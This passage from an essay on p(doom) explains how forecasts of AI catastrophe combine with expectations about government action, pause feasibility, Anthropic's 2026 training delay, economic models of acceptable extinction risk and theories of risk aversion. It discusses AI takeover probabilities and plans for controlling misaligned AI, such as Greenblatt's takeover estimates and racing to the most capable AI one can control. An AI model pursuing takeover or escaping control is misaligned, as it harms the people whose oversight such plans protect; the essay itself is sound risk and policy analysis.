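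Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave a much wider range. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimated the chance of an AI takeover at different levels of political will. He put it at 7% with strong international cooperation, ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition to more powerful AI, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. To give a single p(doom), he would have to combine these figures with a guess about how likely each scenario is. Some questions specify the scenario in their wording. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a Harvard audience about "unimpeded" AI development.

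The way to combine the figures is to multiply the risk under each policy by the probability of that policy, and add up the results:

P(doom) = Σ P(policy) × P(doom | policy)

The vertical bar means "given", and the Σ means that we add one product for each policy. The policies must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Ines and Tomas agree on a definition of doom and a deadline of 2100. They also agree that the risk is 5% if governments impose strict limits on AI and 50% if they don't. They disagree only about how likely governments are to impose those limits. Ines thinks the chance is 20%, and Tomas thinks it is 90%.

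| | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Governments act | 20% × 5% = 1% | 90% × 5% = 4.5% |
| Governments do not act | 80% × 50% = 40% | 10% × 50% = 5% |
| **P(doom)** | **41%** | **9.5%** |

Ines and Tomas agree about the technology, including that strict limits would reduce the risk by 45 percentage points. Ines's p(doom) is more than four times Tomas's because she is more pessimistic about governments. Anyone who heard only the totals would think she was more pessimistic about AI. An argument about whether AI systems can be made safe would not bring their numbers closer together.

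People can also give the same p(doom) and disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy. Farid, like Tomas, says 9.5%, but he thinks the risk is 9.5% whatever governments do, because he expects strict limits to fail. If we compare only the headline numbers, Tomas seems to agree with Farid and disagree with Ines, even though he and Ines have the same view of AI.

Even experts who give figures for the same policy may have different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues described their two scenarios briefly and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different packages of measures. The LEAP survey shows how precise a description has to be. Its panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals'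 access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's models. Many people would call that a government restricting AI, but it did not meet the survey's criterion because Anthropic had already released the models.

P(doom | governments act) may also not show how much government action would change the risk. Governments are more likely to act if AI has already done something frightening, so the futures in which they act may be unusually dangerous. Similarly, people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't, even if the medicine works. Someone could therefore think doom is equally likely whether or not governments act, and still believe that acting would reduce the risk. Ines and Tomas expect limits to reduce the risk by 45 points, which assumes that this effect is absent. To compare policies properly, people have to ask what each would achieve in the same circumstances.

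### When a low number depends on other people's alarm

Tomas might explain his 90% chance of government action by saying that too many people are worried about AI for governments to do nothing. If so, his p(doom) is low because he expects other people's worry to make governments act. But those people may hear "9.5%" as a reason to stop worrying. If they did, governments would be under less pressure, and Tomas's estimate would be too low. If the chance of government action fell to 50%, he would have to raise his p(doom) to 27.5%.

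Some of the LEAP panellists reasoned a little like this, writing that they expected warning events to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The survey specified assumptions about the speed of progress but not about policy, so the panellists' answers include guesses about how governments will respond. A panellist who thinks AI is dangerous but that regulation will arrive in time could give the same answer as one who thinks AI is fairly harmless.

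Some invented numbers make the circularity easier to see. Suppose the chance of governments acting is always twice the public's p(doom), and the risk is still 5% if they act and 50% if they don't. If the public believes 10%, there is a 20% chance that governments act, and the true risk is 41%. If the public believes 41%, there is an 82% chance that they act, and the true risk is about 13%. Both estimates are wrong if the public believes them. The only estimate that would be right if the public believed it is about 26%, which gives governments a roughly 53% chance of acting.

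For most people this hardly matters. One private person's opinion has almost no effect on what governments do, so that person can forecast the political response to AI as they would forecast the weather. It matters more for people with a large audience, such as Hubinger, for a large group who all reason as Tomas does, and for people who will make some of the decisions. If the head of an AI company predicts that no rival will ever slow down, the rivals may conclude that this company will not slow down either, which makes them less likely to do so.

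### Whether to stop using the term

Some of the people most worried about AI would like everyone to stop talking about p(doom). Their main complaint is that the term is ambiguous but sounds exact. Someone who hears "40%" is less likely to ask what the speaker means than someone who hears "I'm worried about AI", which is obviously vague. Two people can therefore exchange numbers without noticing that one means extinction this decade and the other means a loss of control at any time in the future. These critics also think a single percentage makes the risk sound unchangeable, since it leaves out what anyone might do about it.

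They also object on tactical grounds. Most people rarely put probabilities on unique events, and many already find the idea of extinction from AI strange. Presenting the two together makes both easy to dismiss, and opponents often do so by calling the number made up. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change alarmed the public without asking people for their probability of disaster. This may be good advice for campaigners, but it is no reason to think the numbers are meaningless.

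Yudkowsky, who is among the best-known people warning of extinction, also dislikes the question. He proposed instead asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. People can answer "none" or, at the other extreme, name a treaty like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. That treaty would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities worldwide while letting people keep today's safe applications.

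Yudkowsky's question would be useful for Ines, Tomas and Farid. If Ines and Tomas regard 5% as low enough, they would both answer that governments must impose strict limits, and discover that they agree. Farid would say that strict limits aren't enough. The question also draws attention to things people can change.

However, this question is also ambiguous. It does not specify who would adopt the policy, and a law that would be enough if every country passed it might achieve little if only one did. There may be no single minimum, because several different policies might each be enough. The word "prevent" is the biggest problem, since few policies would reduce the risk to zero. Greenblatt's most ambitious plan still leaves a 7% chance of takeover, and people will disagree about whether that counts as prevention. Making the question precise requires naming an acceptable level of risk, so the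 answer again depends on a probability. It also depends on how much risk a person will tolerate, so two people who agree on every forecast could give different answers.

Defenders of p(doom) accept that it is a crude measure. They say that arguing over 30% versus 70% would be pointless, but that many people give figures like 0.1%, and that it helps to know early in a conversation whether the other person is one of them or is at 50%. In their experience, people's views on policy often follow from which group they are in. They add that anyone can remove most of the ambiguity by defining "doom" in a sentence before giving a number.

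I find this reply persuasive for large gaps, provided that people state a deadline.

The LEAP experts' medians ranged from 0.08% to 10%, so someone who says 0.1% for 2030 may not disagree with someone who says 10% for 2100. But when two people have the same outcome and deadline in mind, different expectations about policy can explain only a limited gap between their estimates. P(doom) is a weighted average of the risks under each policy, so anyone who agrees with Ines and Tomas that the risk is 5% if governments act and 50% if they don't must give an estimate between those two figures. A person at 0.1% has to reject the 5%. If that person still accepts the 50%, they must also be at least 99.8% sure that governments will act, because a 0.2% chance of inaction would alone contribute 0.1%. Hardly anyone is that confident about governments, so a person who says 0.1% almost certainly disagrees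 with Ines about AI itself.

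## How a probability leads to a policy recommendation

To work out what to do about AI, people need more than a p(doom), however carefully they define it. They also need to know how much a given policy would change the risk and what downsides it would have.

### The action threshold

Regulators often judge a safety measure by comparing its cost with the harm they expect it to prevent. Applied to AI, the same approach gives a simple rule. A policy is worth adopting when

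(P(doom without it) − P(doom with it)) × loss > cost

Both probabilities must assume the same circumstances apart from the policy. The loss and the cost must be in the same unit, such as lives. Dividing both sides by the loss gives

P(doom without it) − P(doom with it) > cost ÷ loss

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the policy. If doom would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, and a policy would cause 8.2 million deaths, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points. Under this rule, a 1% chance of everyone dying is exactly as bad as the certain death of 82 million people, which many would dispute.

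The left-hand side is a difference, so a person can sometimes estimate it without having a p(doom). In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research for AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal and founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into the field. Gowers reasons that if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). He made this calculation without knowing how worried he ought to be about extinction.

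p(doom) sets an upper limit on how much risk a policy can remove. Gowers's calculation treats a 0.1% reduction as 0.1 percentage points. For someone who puts the total risk at 0.12%, mathematicians would have to eliminate five-sixths of it to achieve that reduction.

Suppose one person's credence in doom is 20% and another's is 0.12%, the estimates for 2100 that worried and sceptical forecasters gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Both believe that a certain policy would remove a tenth of the risk. For the worried person, the risk falls from 20% to 18%, which saves an expected 164 million lives in a population of 8.2 billion. For the sceptic, it falls from 0.12% to 0.108%, which saves an expected 984,000 lives.

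A policy can lead to more deaths without killing anyone if it delays something that would save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would lead to medicine that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million preventable deaths. The table shows how the two people would judge delays of different lengths, assuming that each delay removes the same tenth of the risk.

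| Delay | Cost in lives | Worried person (saves 164 million) | Sceptic (saves about 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | About 115,000 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Two years | 12 million | Accepts | Rejects |
| Thirty years | 180 million | Rejects | Rejects |

The sceptic would accept a delay of up to two months, and the worried person would accept one of up to 27 years. They have no practical disagreement about anything shorter than two months or longer than 27 years. (These costs ignore the chance that nobody survives to take the medicine. Allowing for it would make delay cheaper for the worried person.)

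In this example the gap in p(doom) entirely explains the disagreement, because the two people agree about everything else. Improving the policy would be a hard way to resolve it. Even if a two-year delay removed the entire 0.12% risk, the sceptic would expect it to save fewer than 10 million lives and lose 12 million. The sceptic has to reject the delay unless they revise their estimate of the danger or of the lives lost to delay. The worried person would turn against the same delay if they came to think that it removed only a two-hundredth of the risk, since it would then save only about 8 million lives. A very low p(doom) can therefore be enough to reject a long pause, but support based on a high one still depends heavily on whether the pause would work.

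### How someone at 90% can reject a pause

Ines and Tomas are still arguing about a two-year halt to training more powerful AI systems. Suppose this time that Ines puts the risk of doom without a halt at 90% and Tomas puts it at 2%. They also expect different things from the halt, but both think that a halt that broke down would be worse than no halt, because the developers who ignored it would probably be the less careful ones.

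| | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a halt | 90% | 2% |
| Chance that the halt holds | 10% | 70% |
| Risk if it holds | 60% | 0.5% |
| Risk if it breaks down | 95% | 2.5% |
| **Risk with a halt** | **91.5%** | **1.1%** |

For Ines, the last row is 10% × 60% + 90% × 95%. She thinks the halt would raise the risk by 1.5 percentage points, an expected loss of 123 million lives, so she opposes it even before counting the delay to medicine. Tomas thinks it would lower the risk by 0.9 points and save about 74 million lives. He supports it because that is far more than the 12 million deaths it would cause.

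Ines would support the halt if she thought it had a 15% chance of holding. Her p(doom) without a halt would still be 90%, but with one it would be 89.75%, so she would expect the halt to save about 20 million lives. A demonstration that inspectors could detect secret training runs might therefore win her over, but further proof that AI is dangerous would not.

Many people who work on AI share her doubt that a halt could hold. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, added that this would work only if done internationally,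 and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Someone who agrees with Zhao could oppose one treaty and support a better one without changing their p(doom).

People also disagree about whether governments would manage the risk better than companies do. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants governments to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, admits this would have "many huge problems" but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. Someone just as afraid of AI would want governments to stay out if they expected officials to understand it less well than its developers do, or to take less care once a project was their own.

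The value of a delay also depends on what people can achieve during it. In his September essay, Amodei said that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too limited to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This argument for slowing down doesn't depend on how fast AI is improving, though he has also become more alarmed about that. Someone whose p(doom) has not changed since 2023 could therefore have opposed a pause then and support one now.

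The harm from delay is just as uncertain. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would prevent half of all deaths instead of a tenth, a two-year delay would result in 60 million more deaths, and Tomas would support the halt only narrowly. People who expect much less from AI in medicine will think delay does little harm.

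### Why Amodei keeps building

Many people ask how Amodei can go on building AI given the risk he sees in it. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that at a conference in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, the top of the range that Scribner reports, though he also said that he hated the term p(doom). In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), describes a later interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He may have had different outcomes in mind on the two occasions. If "really, really badly" meant the death of everyone, a 25% chance would amount to an expected loss of about 2 billion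 lives, which makes people's question easy to understand.

Under the rule, however, whether Anthropic should stop depends on how much stopping would lower or raise the risk, not on how large the risk is. Amodei thinks stopping would raise it. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He repeated the reasons he gave in September (AI's benefits and the threat from authoritarian states) and said he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

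He also argues that Anthropic makes its competitors safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concludes that a company run this way could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This is a claim about a difference between two probabilities, as the rule requires. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

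A commenter, Roger Dearnaley, put numbers on this reasoning in the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only about a 60% chance if a rival does. The risk of disaster is then 20% in the first case and 40% in the second. If Anthropic would otherwise have got there first, stopping alone would double the risk. On these figures, someone at Anthropic who puts the risk at 20% still has good reason to continue.

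Anthropic's critics mostly reject the gap between a 20% risk with Anthropic and a 40% risk without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and supports some of the laws that Amodei proposes. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and thinks its racing leads others to race. If the standards are that poor, it matters less which company wins. The 40% is also too high if other companies would slow down somewhat after Anthropic left, as his view of the racing implies. If the risk without Anthropic is 20% or lower, Dearnaley's argument for continuing fails.

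In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the anonymous writer CA23 (2026) disputes a different step. CA23 believes Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead over competitors to do alignment research. On current evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for the research. But CA23 grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

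In the autumn of 2026 this became a wider argument about "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, defines it as the view that people who think their AI company is recklessly building a potentially world-ending technology should leave at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander is also worried about AI, but opposes making this the main strategy. His first choice, as quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. Buterin objects to what he takes to be Alexander's third choice, in which those companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can so that they have time to make it safe before anyone else catches up. He thinks that in practice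 this is the same plan that people who simply want their own side to win would follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also sides with those who want to stop, but says that the practical differences are smaller than they may first appear.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "stopping" involves. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped research on capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows its example.

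Dearnaley's figures can show how much this changes. In them, the risk is 20% if Anthropic continues and 40% if it stops for good while others race on. Suppose the risk would be 10% if its rivals joined the pause, and 22% if they did not and Anthropic resumed from slightly behind. Stopping for good would then reduce the risk only if the chance of the rivals joining was more than two-thirds. A pause that Anthropic could call off would reduce the risk if that chance was more than one-sixth. Two people who both put the chance at 30% should therefore reject the first policy and support the second. If one of them took "stop" to mean the first and the other took it to mean the second, they could argue about whether Anthropic should stop even though they agreed about both policies.

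### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. The weights are the numerical settings a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

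Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week training delay is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research.

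Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei was describing how far the delay might set Anthropic back in the race and Lifland was estimating how much later the danger would arrive. Investors did not seem to think the company had given up much. Nolan reports that its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although other factors may have contributed.

The rule requires an estimate of the reduction in risk, but six weeks and 2 to 3 days are lengths of time. A few extra days would hardly matter if researchers used them as they would any others. But if more than 100 people spend six weeks making the weights harder to steal, they could reduce the risk even if dangerous AI arrives no later. No one in the debate over the delay has published an estimate of that reduction.

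If delaying AI medicine by a year causes 6 million deaths, delaying it by two and a half days causes about 41,000. Dividing by the world's 8.2 billion people gives the threshold, a reduction in risk of about one in 200,000. The sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% should therefore approve of the delay if it removes even half a percent of that risk. Amodei can consistently reject a long pause and choose this delay, and so can people who worry far less than he does.

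His critics object that he had better options than the delay, which the rule as it stands does not take into account. A policy can be better than nothing and still be a poor choice if another would prevent far more harm with similar drawbacks. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes this argument about another of the November measures. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point of no return and that no progress would happen during the waits, which would give humanity 84 extra days. He wrote that he would normally be delighted by three more months of life, but he was appalled because Amodei could have abandoned the project instead.

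Even 84 days may be an overestimate. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. In the same forecasting model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, which Gould and Bostock point out is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Their calculation and Lifland's use the same forecasting model, so they do not confirm each other, and both would be wrong if AI research speeds up differently from how the model assumes.

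Other readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that secretly racing ahead after such a public statement would be egregious, and that somebody inside the company would expose it. Dearnaley thought that critics had overlooked the transfer of staff, which is a sacrifice for Anthropic whatever its training schedule. The transfers seem to be better evidence of a change in priorities than the delay, because a delay can coincide with a gap that was already in the schedule.

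The AI Futures Project's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and says little in the November essay about needing other countries to slow down too. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks that small. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries probably need a deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing the race.

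With that fallback, Lifland accepts much of Amodei's concern about authoritarian states. They disagree about how long alignment will take, whether China would sign, and how a pause would affect the negotiations. These are all disagreements in belief, mostly about what policies would achieve, though the difficulty of alignment also bears on p(doom). Even if Amodei and Lifland had the same p(doom), they would still have nearly all of this left to argue about, and evidence could in principle settle much of it.

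Part of Häggström's case rests on a moral principle he considers obvious, that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do. Dearnaley's figures would not refute this part even if they were correct, because Häggström denies that a company can justify building something so dangerous by arguing that somebody else would build it worse.

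## Risk tolerance and values when the probability is agreed

Suppose Ines and Tomas agree on p(doom) and on how much every policy would change it. They could still disagree about whether to halt AI training. No forecast can settle how bad doom would be or how much a policy's downsides matter, so they could differ on how high p(doom) must be to justify a halt. One of them might also want to give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

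Argument can bear on much of what could still divide Ines and Tomas once they agree on the probability, and evidence can bear on some of it. Stevenson, however, thought that no rational method could settle a disagreement that remains once people share the facts.

### How much extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) weighed the wealth AI might create against the risk that it kills everyone. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of human extinction, a figure he describes as completely made up. People choose how many years to use AI, then stop and keep the living standards they have reached.

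Another year is worth the risk as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a year, so the multiple is roughly 6. Since 1% × 6 is less than 10%, people should start using the AI. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

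How soon that happens depends on a number economists call γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
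| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Two people who agree about everything AI will do could therefore accept very different risks. But if the annual risk were 2%, they would both refuse to start, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Their difference in values affects their decision only when the risk is within a certain range.

The acceptable risk also depends on income. If γ is 2, someone living on half the average American's consumption should accept an annual risk of up to 4%, while someone living on twice the average should refuse anything above about 0.8%. Jones concludes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble on AI, much as Stevenson expected rich and poor men to disagree about the dole.

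If γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how much wealth can improve life. In Jones's calculation with a γ of 2, utility (his measure of how good life is) is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A person offered infinite wealth in place of today's living standards should therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. Jones's second model allows for the 2% annual growth people would have without AI, which halves the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1%. The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking in that model.

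| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Better medicine matters far more than infinite wealth to anyone with a γ of 2 or 3. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and in this model that alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does, because years of life are also what extinction would take away. So two people who agree on p(doom) but seem to differ in risk tolerance may in fact disagree about how much AI will improve medicine.

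People's choices about work, saving and insurance also provide evidence about γ. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite studies that mostly put it above 1, but warn that an individual's financial choices may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat the risk of extinction. Jones doubts low values for a different reason. If γ is 1 or less, infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain annihilation, a conclusion he finds unappealing.

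Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who decides on humanity's behalf whether to build AI that would take over and, if it went well, make the economy grow by 30% a year. With a γ of 1.5, the planner would build it only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%. With a γ of 1 the limit would be 45%, and with a γ of 2 about 0.001%.

These limits are so low for values above 1 partly because of how the two economists value life. At a γ of 1.5, their figures imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With Jones's multiple, their 0.28% limit would rise to about 16%. His multiple comes from the standard American value of about $10 million per life, which economists estimate largely from the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. That evidence counts against the 0.28% limit, although it concerns small risks to individuals.

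People who disagree about building AI may still agree about spending money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway, that it carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending could remove half of that risk. He calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP on reducing the risk every year for a decade. If a life is worth half what he assumes, the figure falls to 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, it rises to 29.5%. When he varied his assumptions across 10 million simulations, the average was 8.1%, though in a third of them the right amount was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

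Even Growiec and Prettner's planner with a γ of 1, who would accept a 45% risk in order to have AI, would give up 87.5% of all consumption each year to remove a 10% risk. In an economy growing by 30% a year, that sacrifice only delays reaching each level of consumption by about seven years.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The parameter γ describes how good different amounts of consumption are, though economists often call it "risk aversion". A person can be cautious for another reason. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has seen. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but it seems quite reasonable for her to choose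 the first, and diminishing returns can't explain that choice.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for such choices, called risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains it by ranking an option's outcomes from worst to best. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is sure of getting at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. With only two outcomes, this gives

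value = worse + r(p) × (better − worse)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function. The function turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, and never falls as p rises. If r(p) is simply p, the result is ordinary expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. A cautious person might use p², which shrinks the weight of any benefit that isn't guaranteed.

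Suppose Ines and Tomas agree that building powerful AI has a 90% chance of a wonderful future, with utility 1, and a 10% chance of doom, with utility 0. They also agree that not building it would guarantee a future with utility 0.85. Tomas uses expected utility and Ines squares the probabilities.

| | Tomas | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 |
| Abstain | 0.85 | 0.85 |

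Tomas wants to build and Ines does not, though they share the same p(doom) and value every outcome identically. They would disagree at any p(doom) between about 8% and 15%. Both would build below that range and abstain above it. Squaring probabilities is fairly strong caution. Someone who does it would prefer 26 certain birds to an even chance of 100. Pettigrew's example of a moderately cautious person raises probabilities to the power 1.5. That person would value building at 0.854 and so narrowly agree with Tomas.

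Ines's caution leads her to abstain only because abstaining is safe in this example. Suppose abstaining instead brought an 85% chance of the wonderful future and a 15% chance of something as bad as doom, perhaps because a reckless rival would build the AI. Its expected utility would still be 0.85, but Ines would value it at 0.72 and would rather build.

According to *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew, Buchak thinks a person's attitude to risk reflects their own judgment about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty, which makes it more than a taste. Someone can therefore ask Ines to defend hers. The traditional objection is that a series of choices can lead people like Ines to accept a certain loss or turn down a certain gain. Buchak disputes this, and argues that maximizing expected utility is only one of several rational ways to decide.

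Her case relies partly on a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so this pair of preferences violates expected utility theory. *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, lists three possible responses: give up the theory, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. For example, winning nothing may feel worse to someone who regrets turning down a certain million. That last response would not help Ines, because nobody would be left to regret an extinction.

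Tomas could argue that maximizing expected utility does best over many gambles, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Insurers rely on this. The argument is much less persuasive for a gamble that humanity cannot repeat if it loses.

Pettigrew shows that caution can also give someone a reason to make human extinction more likely. He imagines a one in 100,000 chance that humanity has a billion years of great happiness, and a one in 10 million chance that it has a billion years of misery. Suppose a moderately cautious person raises the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome to the power 1.5. The misery then gets about five times as much weight as the happiness. If the goodness of a future is its total happiness minus its total suffering, this person should want to make extinction more likely. Most people would reject that, and many would conclude that one of the assumptions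 must be wrong.

### Whose losses count

If only people now alive count, the two-year delay in the previous section must reduce the risk by about 0.15 percentage points to be worthwhile. Pettigrew's happy future would have 10 billion people alive at any time for a billion years, or about 125 million billion lives of 80 years each. Counting all of these lives lowers the threshold to about one in ten billion. The sceptic who rejected the delay would then accept it even if it removed only a tiny fraction of the risk.

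Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would also require extreme sacrifices from everyone now alive to reduce the risk. They therefore conclude that a democratic government could not use the argument to set policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

Others deny that future people count in this way, because someone who never exists does not miss anything. But this view also makes it hard to explain what would be wrong with a policy that ruined the climate. Such a policy would change who met whom and which children were born, so the people living with the damage might not have existed without it.

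Giving more weight to the distant future can favour either caution or risk-taking. In Jones's model of infinite wealth, if AI doesn't affect death rates, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give more weight to the future. But if AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. This result assumes the choice is AI now or never. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until AI is safer, in which case later generations could have both longer lives and less risk.

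The harm from waiting falls on people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only their interests, and compares developing superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ageing and disease. If a person has 40 years left and would live for 1,400 with the help of successful AI, developing superintelligence would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of death was below about 97%. Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety research and the declining value of extra years, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off favours moving even sooner.

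In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds this position abhorrent. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, so he probably disagrees with Bostrom about more than values. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic pointed out that people alive today also care about their children and the world carrying on. Someone who would accept a 50% risk to extend their own life might not accept the same risk for their daughter. Bostrom says that his paper leaves out important considerations that anyone looking for the best timing overall would have to include.

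His comparison also raises the question of consent, since a surgeon operates on one patient who has agreed to it. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to take the gamble on everyone's behalf, and think these people's careers suggest unusually little fear of existential risk. A survey by Saeri and colleagues found a similar imbalance. The experts thought nearly every part of society was vulnerable to AI, but placed most of the responsibility on developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues add that vulnerable people have little recourse.

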